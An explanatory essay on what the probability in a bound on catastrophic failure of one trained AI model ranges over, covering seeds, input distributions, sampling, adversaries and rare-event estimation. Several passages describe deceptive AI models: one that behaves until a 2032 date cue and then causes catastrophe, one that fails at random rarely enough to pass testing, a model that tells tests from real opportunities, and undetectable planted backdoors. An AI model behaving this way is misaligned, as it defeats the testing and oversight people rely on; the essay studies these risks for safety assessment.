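# What the probability ranges over in bounds on catastrophic failure of one trained model

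## Where chance enters between training a model and a catastrophe

A bound on catastrophic failure is a claim that an AI model will cause a catastrophe with a probability no higher than some figure, such as one in a million. The meaning of that figure depends on what the probability ranges over. For a die, it ranges over throws, and for a medical trial, it may range over patients. For an AI model, one in a million could be the share of situations in which the model fails, the best chance an attacker has of making it fail, or the share of models that would fail if the developer trained many in the same way. It could also express how strongly the evidence supports the belief that this one model is dangerous. A model can do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

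It is hardest to say what the probability ranges over when the bound concerns one particular model, because its developer trained it once and a catastrophe may leave nobody able to repeat the trial. We can find the candidates by following such a model from training to deployment and noting each point where things could have gone differently.

### Four sources of variation

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output. The training recipe is everything that determines those weights except the random draw: the data, procedure, settings and software. A training run executes the recipe once with one random seed (the number that starts the computer's random number generator) and produces one set of weights. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, write this as *h* ~ *R*, meaning that the finished model *h* is a sample from the recipe *R*.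 In their experiments, which adapt existing language models to a narrow task, the seed determines which examples a run takes from a larger pool and in what order, the starting values of any new weights, and which parts of the network the procedure randomly switches off during training.

The random seed usually has little effect on how training turns out. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs of small language models to five existing ones and found highly consistent training overall, with some outliers. Occasionally, though, the effect is large. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight runs that differed only in starting weights and data order. Five converged to a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. A developer would notice such failures immediately. It is harder to tell whether a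 seed can also make a model dangerous while leaving its ordinary test scores intact, and perplexity figures can't settle this.

Once trained, the model receives inputs such as questions, documents, or the state of a computer it operates. An input distribution assigns a probability to each input the model might receive. In a laboratory, researchers specify this distribution. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, for example, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated racing car on tracks that a program generated by fixed rules, so each track had a definite probability. Nobody specifies a distribution like this for what the public will type into a chatbot next year.

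A language model's output can vary even when its weights and input are fixed. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software converts these scores into probabilities, and a decoder usually picks the next token by a random draw. The resulting variation is called sampling randomness. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how one draw can have larger effects when the model acts as an agent. A different token can produce a different tool call, which returns different information and leads to a different decision about, for example, a customer's refund. The paper also lists other sources of variation, such as live databases, changing web pages, and small numerical differences that depend on which other requests the server is processing.

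Sampling randomness can change whether a safety-trained model refuses a harmful request. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) put the same harmful requests to several models under five sampling seeds and counted how often the verdict flipped between refusal and compliance. At temperature 1, which does not reduce the randomness of sampling, the verdict flipped for 12 to 24 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where the decoder always takes the top-scoring token, it still flipped for 5 to 12 per cent. Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from the automatic judge that scored the answers, which accounted for at least 9 of 81 flips for one model.

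The last source is an adversary, someone or something that chooses inputs to cause failure. Unlike the seed, ordinary inputs and sampled tokens, an adversary's choices have no probability distribution. An analyst can invent one, perhaps by supposing that one user in ten thousand is malicious and that a malicious user tries a certain trick one time in fifty, but those numbers are guesses about people. The usual alternative is to assign no probability to the adversary's choices and ask what happens on the worst input it could find.

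### One event, several probabilities

All of this fits into one function. Uesato and colleagues write failure as *c*(*x*, *z*), which equals 1 if the system fails catastrophically and 0 if it does not. Here *x* is the situation the experimenter can set, and *z* collects everything random in the agent and its surroundings. They hold the weights fixed throughout. Adding the weights *w* as a third argument gives *c*(*w*, *x*, *z*), and with capital letters for quantities that vary at random, the probabilities in play are these:

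- E[*c*(*W*, *X*, *Z*)], the average over training runs, inputs and sampling noise together;
- *p*(*w*) = E[*c*(*w*, *X*, *Z*)], the failure rate of one finished model over its input distribution;
- *f*(*w*, *x*) = P(*c*(*w*, *x*, *Z*) = 1), the failure rate of one finished model on one input;
- max over *x* of *f*(*w*, *x*), the failure rate on the worst input.

With all three arguments fixed, no probability remains, and *c* is just 0 or 1.

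These probabilities can differ widely, as an invented case shows. Suppose that one training run in ten yields a flawed model, and the other nine yield models with no catastrophic inputs (inputs on which the model would behave in a way that must never occur). A flawed model has exactly one catastrophic input among a million equally likely prompts, and half of its sampled outputs on that prompt are catastrophic.

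| Held fixed | Left to vary | Probability of catastrophe on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Training run, prompt, sampling | 1 in 20 million |
| The weights of a flawed model | Prompt, sampling | 1 in 2 million |
| The weights of a flawed model and its worst prompt | Sampling | 1 in 2 |
| The weights, the prompt and the random draws | Nothing | 0 or 1 |

Every row is correct, and the first three can describe the same model at the same time. A press release could quote the first row and a critic the third, both without arithmetical error.

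The second and third rows differ in whether the bound holds on average over prompts or for every prompt. The flawed model's probability of failure is at most one in a million when averaged over prompts, but it is higher on some prompts. A bound that holds for every prompt also holds on average, but the reverse isn't true. Statisticians make the same distinction when they ask how often a predicted range contains the true answer. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) distinguish a guarantee that averages over all cases from one that holds for (almost) every individual case, and note that a patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her case, whatever its average.

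A bound on the average failure rate still limits how common the bad cases can be. If the average is at most ε, then by Markov's inequality, inputs with a failure rate of *t* or more make up at most ε/*t* of the inputs the model receives. With ε at one in a million and *t* at one half, that is at most two prompts in a million. This is reassuring for ordinary users, but it doesn't stop an adversary who needs only one such prompt.

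The meaning of "the worst input" also depends on whether the adversary chooses it before or after the weights are drawn. Suppose each flawed model in the invented case has its own catastrophic prompt, placed at random among the million. An adversary who must commit to a prompt before training has a 1 in 20 million chance of success. An adversary who can study the finished weights and find the prompt has a 1 in 20 chance, averaged over training runs. Real models share some weaknesses but not others. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that the prompts that defeat a small model's safeguards depend far more on its particular pretraining run than on its training data, although different runs still have many weaknesses in common.

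### A coin under a hand

The word "probability" also covers both events that have yet to happen and outcomes that are already fixed but unknown. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes a demonstration with a coin. Before he tosses it, people readily give heads a probability of one half. He then tosses it, peeks, covers it, and asks for their probability now. Most hesitate, then grudgingly repeat one half, even though the coin has landed and the outcome is no longer random.

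Before the toss, one half is an aleatory probability, which describes variation across repetitions of a random process. After the toss, it is an epistemic probability, or credence, which describes how strongly the evidence supports a claim that is already true or false. Spiegelhalter, who has peeked, should give a different number from his audience, and neither would be wrong. Both kinds of probability follow the same rules of arithmetic, so people switch between them without noticing.

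Before a training run, "one run in ten yields a flawed model" describes the training process. Once the run ends, the model either has a catastrophic prompt or lacks one, so "one in ten" can only describe what somebody knows about it, as with a coin that has landed but is still covered. Checking the model is harder than uncovering the coin, because a developer can have all of the model's weights and still be unable to tell what it would do on a prompt that nobody has tried.

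In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on engineering risk, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) argue that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the person building the analysis. Uncertainty is epistemic if that person sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. Computers give this view some support. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a model's output is a draw from a distribution only until someone fixes the state of the random number generator. If that state, the weights, the context, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment are all fixed, the model produces the same output every time. The training seed is often not chosen at random in the first place. Choi and colleagues examined the documentation of 198 randomly chosen fine-tuned models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 110 that listed a fixed seed, 92 gave the number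 42, usually the training library's default. Talking about the chance that such a run goes wrong therefore means imagining other seeds that the developer might as well have used.

### Two recipes with the same average

Two hypothetical training recipes illustrate the difference. Under recipe A, one run in 100 yields a model that is certain to cause a catastrophe in any deployment, and the other 99 yield models that never cause one. Under recipe B, every run yields a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in each deployment, independently of its other deployments. A deployment here means one period of use, so *x* now stands for everything the model encounters in that period and *p*(*w*) for its failure rate per deployment.

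| | *p*(*w*) for a finished model | Average over training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 1 for one model in 100, 0 for the rest | 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1% |
| Recipe B | 0.01 for every model | 1% |

Someone who trains one model and deploys it once faces a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe either way, and the outcome of that deployment cannot reveal which recipe produced the model. The dangers are different all the same. Under recipe A all the variation lies in the weights. The matter is settled on the day training ends, and anyone able to read the weights well enough could say which models to destroy. Under recipe B all of it lies in the inputs and the sampling, and sorting the models would be pointless because they are all equally dangerous. (The recipes also diverge once the same model faces many deployments or tests.)

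*It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) gives an example from outside AI that closely fits the pair. A computer program prints either 0 or 1, and an onlooker does not know how it works. It might compute the 10,000th binary digit of pi, so that every run prints the same thing, or it might use a source of physical randomness, so that the answer varies from run to run. The onlooker is equally unsure about a single printout in both cases. A model from recipe A is like the pi program, and a model from recipe B is like the random one.

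People disagree about whether a given model from recipe A has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A puzzle of Laplace's, retold in Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability*, suggests why. Someone hands over a coin and truthfully says that it is biased, without saying which way. A sensible credence in heads is one half, since nothing favours either side, but the coin's own probability of landing heads is unknown and certainly not one half. In the same way, 1 per cent is a sensible credence that a model from recipe A will cause a catastrophe, but the model's own failure rate is either 0 or 1.

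The same two dangers arise in nuclear safety. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts from the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B power station, which has two channels that can each shut down the reactor. One runs on about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible that so much code was faultless, so the requirement was a failure rate of at most one in a thousand demands, which is the kind of number in recipe B. The other channel is hard-wired and simple enough to ask whether it contains any design fault at all. The probability that it does is closer to recipe A, although a faulty channel might fail only occasionally, while recipe A's bad model is certain to fail.

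To make sense of "the probability that this design is imperfect" when there is only one design, Littlewood and Rushby suggest thinking of the program as a random selection from the set of all programs, with the odds determined by the problem and by how the engineers work. The probability of imperfection is then the share of faulty programs under those odds. They treat this probability as aleatory, like the failure rate per demand, and reserve "epistemic" for the assessors' doubt about the two values. If both values were known, the chance that the whole system fails on a random demand would be at most their product. For example, one in a thousand and one in a hundred would give a bound of one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby present the random selection as a device for reasoning, but it is closer to literal for a trained model, because a developer with enough money could run the training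 recipe again with another seed.

### Two meanings of "one-shot"

Developers seldom have that much money to spare, so they usually draw the weights only once. This is the first sense in which a trained model is one-shot. Limited computing power can have the same effect even in research on models far smaller than the leading ones. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) uses a single run for each configuration in its main experiments for this reason, and adds two further seeds per approach in a separate check. For the largest models, the other draws from the recipe are usually runs that the developer could have made but did not.

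In its other sense, "one-shot" concerns whether anyone can try again after a failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) opens with the Viking 1 lander, which worked for six years on the surface of Mars, where no technician could reach it. A reader commenting on the essay proposed defining a critical try as one that is likely to prevent further attempts, and applied the definition to an asteroid on course for Earth. If there is time to send a mission, watch the result and send another, the asteroid only sets a deadline. If the plan is a shield close to Earth, it can be fully tested only when the asteroid arrives, so the plan gets one try.

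A try can be critical, in that failure would be final, and still be very safe. Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, gives the example of sipping from a new bottle of water. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker could not learn from the mistake, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. Carlsmith adds that developers can still learn from failures short of the final one, for example by catching an AI system trying to seize power. Yudkowsky's defenders in the comments reply that he never denied this, and that the dispute is over whether people will learn enough beforehand.

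Neither sense of "one-shot" implies the other. A company that trains a spam filter once has drawn its weights once, but it can train another if the filter works badly. A developer could also train a hundred models from one recipe and deploy them in turn, so that the weights vary from trial to trial, but any one of them might cause a catastrophe that ends the sequence. When the weights are drawn only once, a failure rate over training runs mostly describes models that do not exist. If a catastrophe would be final, anyone able to read the record of past deployments will find no catastrophes in it, whether the true rate is one in a million or one in ten.

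## First view: count failures over inputs and sampled outputs, with the weights fixed

The first view fixes the weights and takes the probability of catastrophe to be *p*(*w*), the failure rate of one finished model over its inputs and sampled outputs. It builds on the fact that a developer who has drawn the weights only once can still test them on as many different prompts as money allows. This testing need not endanger anyone if the model only proposes actions and something checks each proposal before anyone carries it out.

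The main argument for this view is that only the deployed weights can cause harm. If a power company runs model *w*, the company's safety depends on what *w* does, and *w* is no more dangerous if other runs of the same recipe would have turned out badly. For a model from recipe A, we need to find out whether its own failure rate is 0 or 1.

The failure rate *p*(*w*) is also a definite number once the input distribution and the token sampling method are specified, just as the number of six-digit primes is definite whether or not anyone has counted them. Defining the failure rate doesn't require considering other training seeds.

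### A detector and a distribution

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives this probability its best-known form. The center (ARC), a non-profit research group, imagines an AI engineering assistant *M* that receives a project description *x* and suggests an action *M*(*x*). A catastrophe detector *C* examines the action and outputs 1 if it would cause large-scale harm, and 0 otherwise. ARC wants to know

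P(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1), with *x* drawn from *D*,

where *D* is a chosen distribution of project descriptions. By ARC's standard, destroying all life on Earth counts as a catastrophe, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not.

The measured probability is only as accurate as the detector, and ARC does not yet know how to build a good one. Its default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system that gets more time to think than *M* did, can query *M* about each part of the action, and can run its own experiments. If the weaker system catches bad actions only occasionally, the measured probability will be too low, but it may still be much higher for a dangerous model than for a harmless one. If *M* can identify catastrophic actions that the weaker system can never recognise, *M* can be dangerous and still have a measured probability of zero.

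In ARC's notation *M* is a function, so the same *x* always produces the same action and the only randomness is in the choice of *x*. A chatbot that samples its answers fits the formula if *x* includes the random numbers that the decoder uses, but this merges two kinds of risk that call for different tests. In the notation used earlier, *p*(*w*) is the average of *f*(*w*, *x*), the failure rate on one fixed input, over all the inputs in *D*. Suppose a brittle model fails every time on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while a leaky model fails one time in a million on every prompt. Both have a *p*(*w*) of one in a million. Someone who asks the same ordinary question a million times has a 63 per cent chance of making the leaky model fail and almost no chance with the brittle one. Someone who searches for a bad prompt may find one that makes the brittle model fail every time, but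 searching doesn't help with the leaky model because its failure rate is the same on every prompt.

### How far clean tests go

Suppose a tester draws *n* inputs independently from *D*, runs the model once on each, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester can rule out any *p* that would make a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The largest *p* that survives satisfies

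(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A hundred clean trials therefore support an upper bound of about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The 95 per cent describes the testing procedure. If the model's failure rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than one in 20 batches of *n* tests would be clean.

For a target of one in a billion, the tester needs 3 billion trials without a failure. At ten seconds of computing each, that is about 950 machine-years, or most of a year on a thousand machines. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion trials. A model that only just meets the target, with a failure rate of exactly one in a billion, will fail at least once in 3 billion trials 95 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a model needs a true failure rate of about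 one in 28 billion.

Even a failure rate of one in a billion may be too high, because language models answer billions of queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At a billion queries a day, that rate gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe each day. If *p* is the failure rate, the chance of any failure in *N* uses is at most *Np*, and *n* clean trials support an upper bound on *p* of 3/*n*. To bound the chance of any failure at 1 per cent, the tester therefore needs 300*N* clean trials before deployment, which is 300 times the number of uses in the whole deployment. ARC describes a model that could exploit a shortfall in testing without ever telling a test from real use. It would act catastrophically at random, rarely enough to get through training but often enough to do so eventually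 in deployment, which usually lasts longer.

When the true failure rate is far below 1/*n*, a test of *n* random samples will rarely include a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that random testing then gives the same estimate, zero, for rates of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰.

### Making rare failures common

Uesato and colleagues ran into this problem in 2018 with an agent that drove a simulated racing car. The finished agent crashed so rarely on random tracks that ordinary testing could miss its failures entirely. Weaker versions from earlier in training crashed more often, so the researchers trained a predictor on those crashes and used it to pick dangerous situations for the finished agent. This found failures, and estimated how common they were, orders of magnitude faster than random testing. The method relies on the finished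 agent failing in roughly the same situations as the weaker versions.

Choosing dangerous situations on purpose would normally inflate the failure rate, but importance sampling corrects for this. If an input has probability *D*(*x*) under *D* and the tester instead draws it with probability *q*(*x*), each failure counts as *D*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) rather than 1. Suppose the only catastrophic input has a probability of one in a billion under *D*, and the tester draws it once in a thousand trials. Each hit then counts as one millionth of a failure, so the average is one in a billion, which is the correct rate. The tester needs thousands of trials instead of billions, but must first know roughly which inputs are likely to cause failures.

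Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on language models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any chatbot. The models always output their top-scoring token, so only the inputs varied. A "failure" meant outputting a particular target token, which was harmless. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random Python tokens ending in a colon, with every token drawn independently. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to establish the true probabilities, and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) runs of the model, too few for random sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

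Two of the methods used importance sampling. One favoured input tokens that, on average, raise the target's score. The other took a guided random walk through whole inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that matter only together. Two further methods used what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation. This records the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution lies where the target would score highest, without searching for a failing input. The better of these two methods splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, which turns *n* real samples into *n*² synthetic ones.

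Both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods, and the simpler extrapolation method did hardly better than random sampling. Of the importance sampling methods, the token-by-token one did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton still favour extrapolation in the long run, because importance sampling fails whenever nobody can find a failing input. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard cryptographic scrambling. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

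The ranking depends partly on how one scores the methods. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule cannot handle estimates of exactly zero, which many methods returned, so they first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those true probabilities in a real deployment. They confirm that importance sampling often collapses to zero for the rarest targets, which is the worst error for a safety estimate because it looks like perfect safety. Their own method also works on activations, and breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For instance, nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten make up an event of one in a billion. This method often beat the older extrapolation method when over- and underestimates counted about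 equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could score better because it tends to overestimate, which is the better error for a bound on catastrophe.

### One question asked ten thousand times

Angell and colleagues study the other source of chance. They fix the query and let the output vary, so they estimate *f*(*w*, *x*). They gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no tricks to bypass the safeguards. They first collected one answer per request by always choosing the top-scoring token, then sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1. A separate model judged which answers were harmful.

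| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, top-scoring tokens | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

By the usual test, then, four of the five models look almost perfectly safe, but most of them are leaky.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also use importance sampling, this time over outputs. They build an unsafe version of each model by adding to its internal activations a "steering vector" that pushes it towards harmful answers. They then soften the change, for example by letting the original model take over after the first part of an answer, and choose the settings that should give the least noisy estimates. Each harmful answer from the unsafe version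 counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it. The estimates match those from brute-force sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

Some of the estimates go much lower, down to five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which 10,000 ordinary samples cannot confirm. Importance sampling can also miss a failure without warning if the unsafe version rarely fails in the same way as the original. And if the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to fail at that rate.

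The study's most important finding for *p*(*w*) is that rewording a request can greatly change the estimated chance of failure. A different AI model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, none designed to defeat safeguards. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, it was 19 per cent. If users were equally likely to choose any of the 26 wordings, that one alone would make the average risk nearly 8,000 times that of the original question. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate over a distribution of prompts, even when they all mean the same thing.

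Angell and colleagues then forecast the worst case among untested prompts. If a share *F*(τ) of prompts have a failure rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts has a failure rate above τ is 1 − *F*(τ)^*n*. They estimated *F* from 30 per cent of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the remaining 70 per cent well. But they split the rewordings at random, so both sets came from the same distribution.

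### Estimates that need no samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to do better than sampling by analysing the weights directly. *Competing with sampling* explains the idea with a detector that raises the alarm only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, while someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each one separately with about 3 million runs in total.

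The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A model that sometimes decides to cause harm might well be built like this, with one internal decision triggering all three. To address this problem, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, calls for breaking a model into parts that are individually simple and also look uncorrelated to a reasoner with limited computing power, so that they cannot "conspire".

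ARC's main result so far concerns a much simpler kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternately multiply their inputs by weights and apply a simple non-linear function. The weights are random, as they are before training. Given the weights and a bell-shaped distribution of inputs, the paper's algorithm estimates the network's average output without running the network on any inputs. It calculates the means, variances, correlations and higher-order summaries of the activations in the first layer, uses them to approximate the same summaries in the next layer, and continues layer by layer to the output.

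To reach a given accuracy, random sampling takes time proportional to the square of the network's width, while the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to the width. On networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did. The advantage grows for rare events. Using as much computation as about 5,700 random samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30 per cent, on networks where that much sampling would nearly always have returned zero.

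Wu and colleagues stress that their algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and averages over inputs, which physicists call a quenched average. Most theory of random networks instead averages over weights with the input fixed. Their algorithm therefore estimates the kind of quantity used in the first view. However, their accuracy guarantee holds only on average over randomly drawn weights. The algorithm does well on most random networks but could be badly wrong about a particular one, and someone assessing a single network would not necessarily know.

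Training makes this worse, because it selects weights for what they do. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the algorithm tracks the simplest ways activations depart from a bell curve, but specific, more complicated departures can matter much more in a trained network. ARC hopes to follow a network through training and update the estimate at each step, but has not yet worked out how. Deep networks are difficult even with random weights. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, published in June 2026, says that ARC's methods "break down as the depth grows" and invites outsiders to improve them. The contest's second phase, described in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, used random networks 16 layers deep and closed in October 2026. Estimating such probabilities accurately for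 every possible network is at least NP-hard, so it is almost certainly infeasible. ARC therefore aims only for estimates good enough to detect a model that deliberately causes harm.

### A model that waits for 2032

Better estimation cannot help if *D* is the wrong distribution. Suppose a model behaves perfectly until something in its input shows that the year is 2032, and then causes a catastrophe. On any distribution without that cue, its failure rate is zero. Three billion clean trials on prompts from 2026 would estimate that rate accurately, and a perfect analysis of the weights over the same distribution would give zero too, but neither would measure the failure rate in 2032. That rate would be higher because the inputs had changed, even though the weights had not.

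*p*(*w*) therefore depends on both the model and the distribution. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this about their own estimates in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They generate prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens from a second language model's vocabulary, then estimate how often twelve models respond with extremely long answers (or, for ten of them, endless repetition). Changing the second model changes the prompt distribution, and the estimated probabilities change substantially. They warn against treating the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

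A bound under the test distribution *D* carries over to the deployment distribution *D*′ if, for some finite *K*, no input is more than *K* times as likely under *D*′ as under *D*. The failure rate under *D*′ is then at most *K* times the rate under *D*, because each input's contribution to the rate grows by at most a factor of *K*. For the 2032 model and prompts from 2026, no finite *K* exists, so the test gives no bound on failures in deployment. The remedy is to choose a *D* that includes every input the model might meet. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* proposes a distribution that gives each of these inputs some probability, however small.

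A wider test distribution requires a tighter bound. If *K* is a million, a bound of one in a billion in deployment requires a bound of 10⁻¹⁵ on the test distribution, which would take 3 million billion clean trials to establish by sampling. This is largely why ARC needs methods that can bound probabilities far too small for sampling to detect. A wide distribution also contains many strange inputs, so the definition of catastrophe has to be strict. Otherwise, as Wu and Hilton point out, a harmless model might trigger the detector by accident and look dangerous.

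ARC has two rough ideas for constructing such a distribution. One is to add noise to the training inputs. At the extreme, every possible input is equally likely, so the distribution includes any catastrophic inputs that exist, but most of its inputs look nothing like what the model will encounter. The other is to treat the methods of a red team (people or AI systems assigned to make the model fail) as a distribution over inputs, and to estimate the team's chance of success even if it never succeeds.

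The year 2032 is easy to test for once somebody has thought of it. If mentioning the date is enough to trigger the failure, a tester who does so in one prompt in a thousand will probably see it within 3,000 prompts. A more capable model might fail only on stronger evidence than a mention, and ARC warns that a highly intelligent system may not be fooled by staged opportunities. ARC hopes that even a very careful deceptive model will sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity. If that happened once in a trillion tests, sampling would miss it, but the failure rate would be above zero and a good enough analysis of the weights could in principle detect it.

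That hope fails if the model is triggered by a cue that the testers do not know about or cannot produce. ARC concedes this, and gives the example of a model triggered by the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts somebody will solve one day. The testers cannot put the solution in a prompt, because nobody has it yet. ARC responds that its estimates must use an input distribution that reflects all the information the model has about its future. According to the same ARC researcher, ARC had spent very little time on real-world distributions by mid-2026. The researcher argues that it is safe to learn about them from samples, because nobody has optimised the world's inputs to look harmless, whereas training may have optimised the model to look harmless. Sampling works for estimating how often people ask for help with homework, but not for the model triggered by the year 2032, because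 no sample collected in 2026 contains a conversation from that year.

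## Second view: assume the worst adversary and leave probability only to coin flips

The second view assumes that an adversary will send the model the worst input it can find, so it needs no input distribution. It uses probability only for things that nobody chooses, such as the training seed and the random draws that pick each token. A bound that holds against every possible adversary also holds for every input distribution, including the distribution of next year's inputs.

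This view suits cases where an opponent studies the model before acting. Even if a model rarely fails on the developer's test distribution, an attacker will look for failures on inputs that are improbable under that distribution. If the developer widens the distribution, the attacker looks elsewhere. Records of past attacks don't provide a reliable distribution either, because attackers abandon tricks that no longer work and invent new ones.

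*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The bank tests it on held-out customer data and finds it accurate. But the supplier has built in a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and sells this service to applicants. Such altered applications almost never arise by chance, so random checks miss them, but every applicant who buys the service submits one.

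### The cryptographic definition

Cryptographers have a standard way to reason about such opponents. In a digital signature scheme, a key generation algorithm flips coins and outputs a secret key, which the signer uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The adversary gets the public key and can ask for signatures on any messages it likes. It wins if it then produces a valid signature on a message that the signer never signed. The scheme is secure if, for every efficient adversary *A*,

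P(*A* wins when the security parameter is *n*) is negligible in *n*.

The security parameter *n* is roughly the length of the key. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*. The probability ranges only over the coin flips of the key generator, the signer and the adversary. A function ε(*n*) is negligible if, for every *c* > 0, it stays below *n*^(−*c*) from some *n* onwards. For example, the chance of guessing an *n*-bit key in one try is 2^(−*n*), which is negligible. At *n* = 128 it is about 3 in 10³⁹.

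The adversary is an algorithm that must be fixed before the key generator flips its coins, although it runs afterwards and sees the public key. It can exploit any weakness that keys have in general, but because it was fixed first, it can contain the particular secret key only by luck.

To apply the definition to AI, we can put training in the place of key generation. In the notation used earlier, a recipe would be secure if, for every efficient adversary *A*,

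P(*c*(*W*, *A*(*W*), *Z*) = 1) is negligible in *n*,

where *W* is the set of weights that training produces, *A*(*W*) is the input that the adversary chooses after studying them, and *Z* is the sampling randomness.

| Signature scheme | AI model |
|---|---|
| Key generation | Training run |
| Public key | What the attacker can see: the weights, or only the model's answers |
| Secret key | None in ordinary training |
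| Signer's coin flips | Sampling randomness |
| Adversary's coin flips | Adversary's coin flips |
| Forged signature | Input that leads to a catastrophe |
| Security parameter | No obvious counterpart |

The analogy also requires an unpredictable seed. Many fine-tuning runs always use the seed 42. A key generator that did the same would be useless, because anyone could rerun it and get the same secret key.

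A model can meet this definition and still have catastrophic inputs everywhere. Goldwasser and colleagues show how a malicious trainer can alter any classifier so that, with a secret key, the trainer can change any input slightly and flip the answer. Someone without the key who can only query the original and altered classifiers cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ. For two simple kinds of network, the trainer can hide the alteration even from people who see all the weights and training data, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. A bound on efficient adversaries therefore limits what outsiders can find, but dangerous inputs may still exist and somebody may know how to produce them.

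### An attack with the answer written in

The definition fails when the weights are fixed. Suppose model *w* has a catastrophic input *x*\*. An adversary whose whole program is "print *x*\*" needs no search and hardly any computing time, so no limit on efficiency excludes it. This adversary is certain to win if the model always responds to *x*\* in the same way, while every adversary loses if no catastrophic input exists. The best adversary's chance of winning is therefore 1 or 0, and determining which requires finding out whether a catastrophic input exists.

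Sampling randomness changes this only slightly. The best single attempt succeeds with probability max over *x* of *f*(*w*, *x*), which was one half for the flawed model in the first section's invented case. Ten attempts with the same prompt would raise the chance of at least one success to 99.9 per cent.

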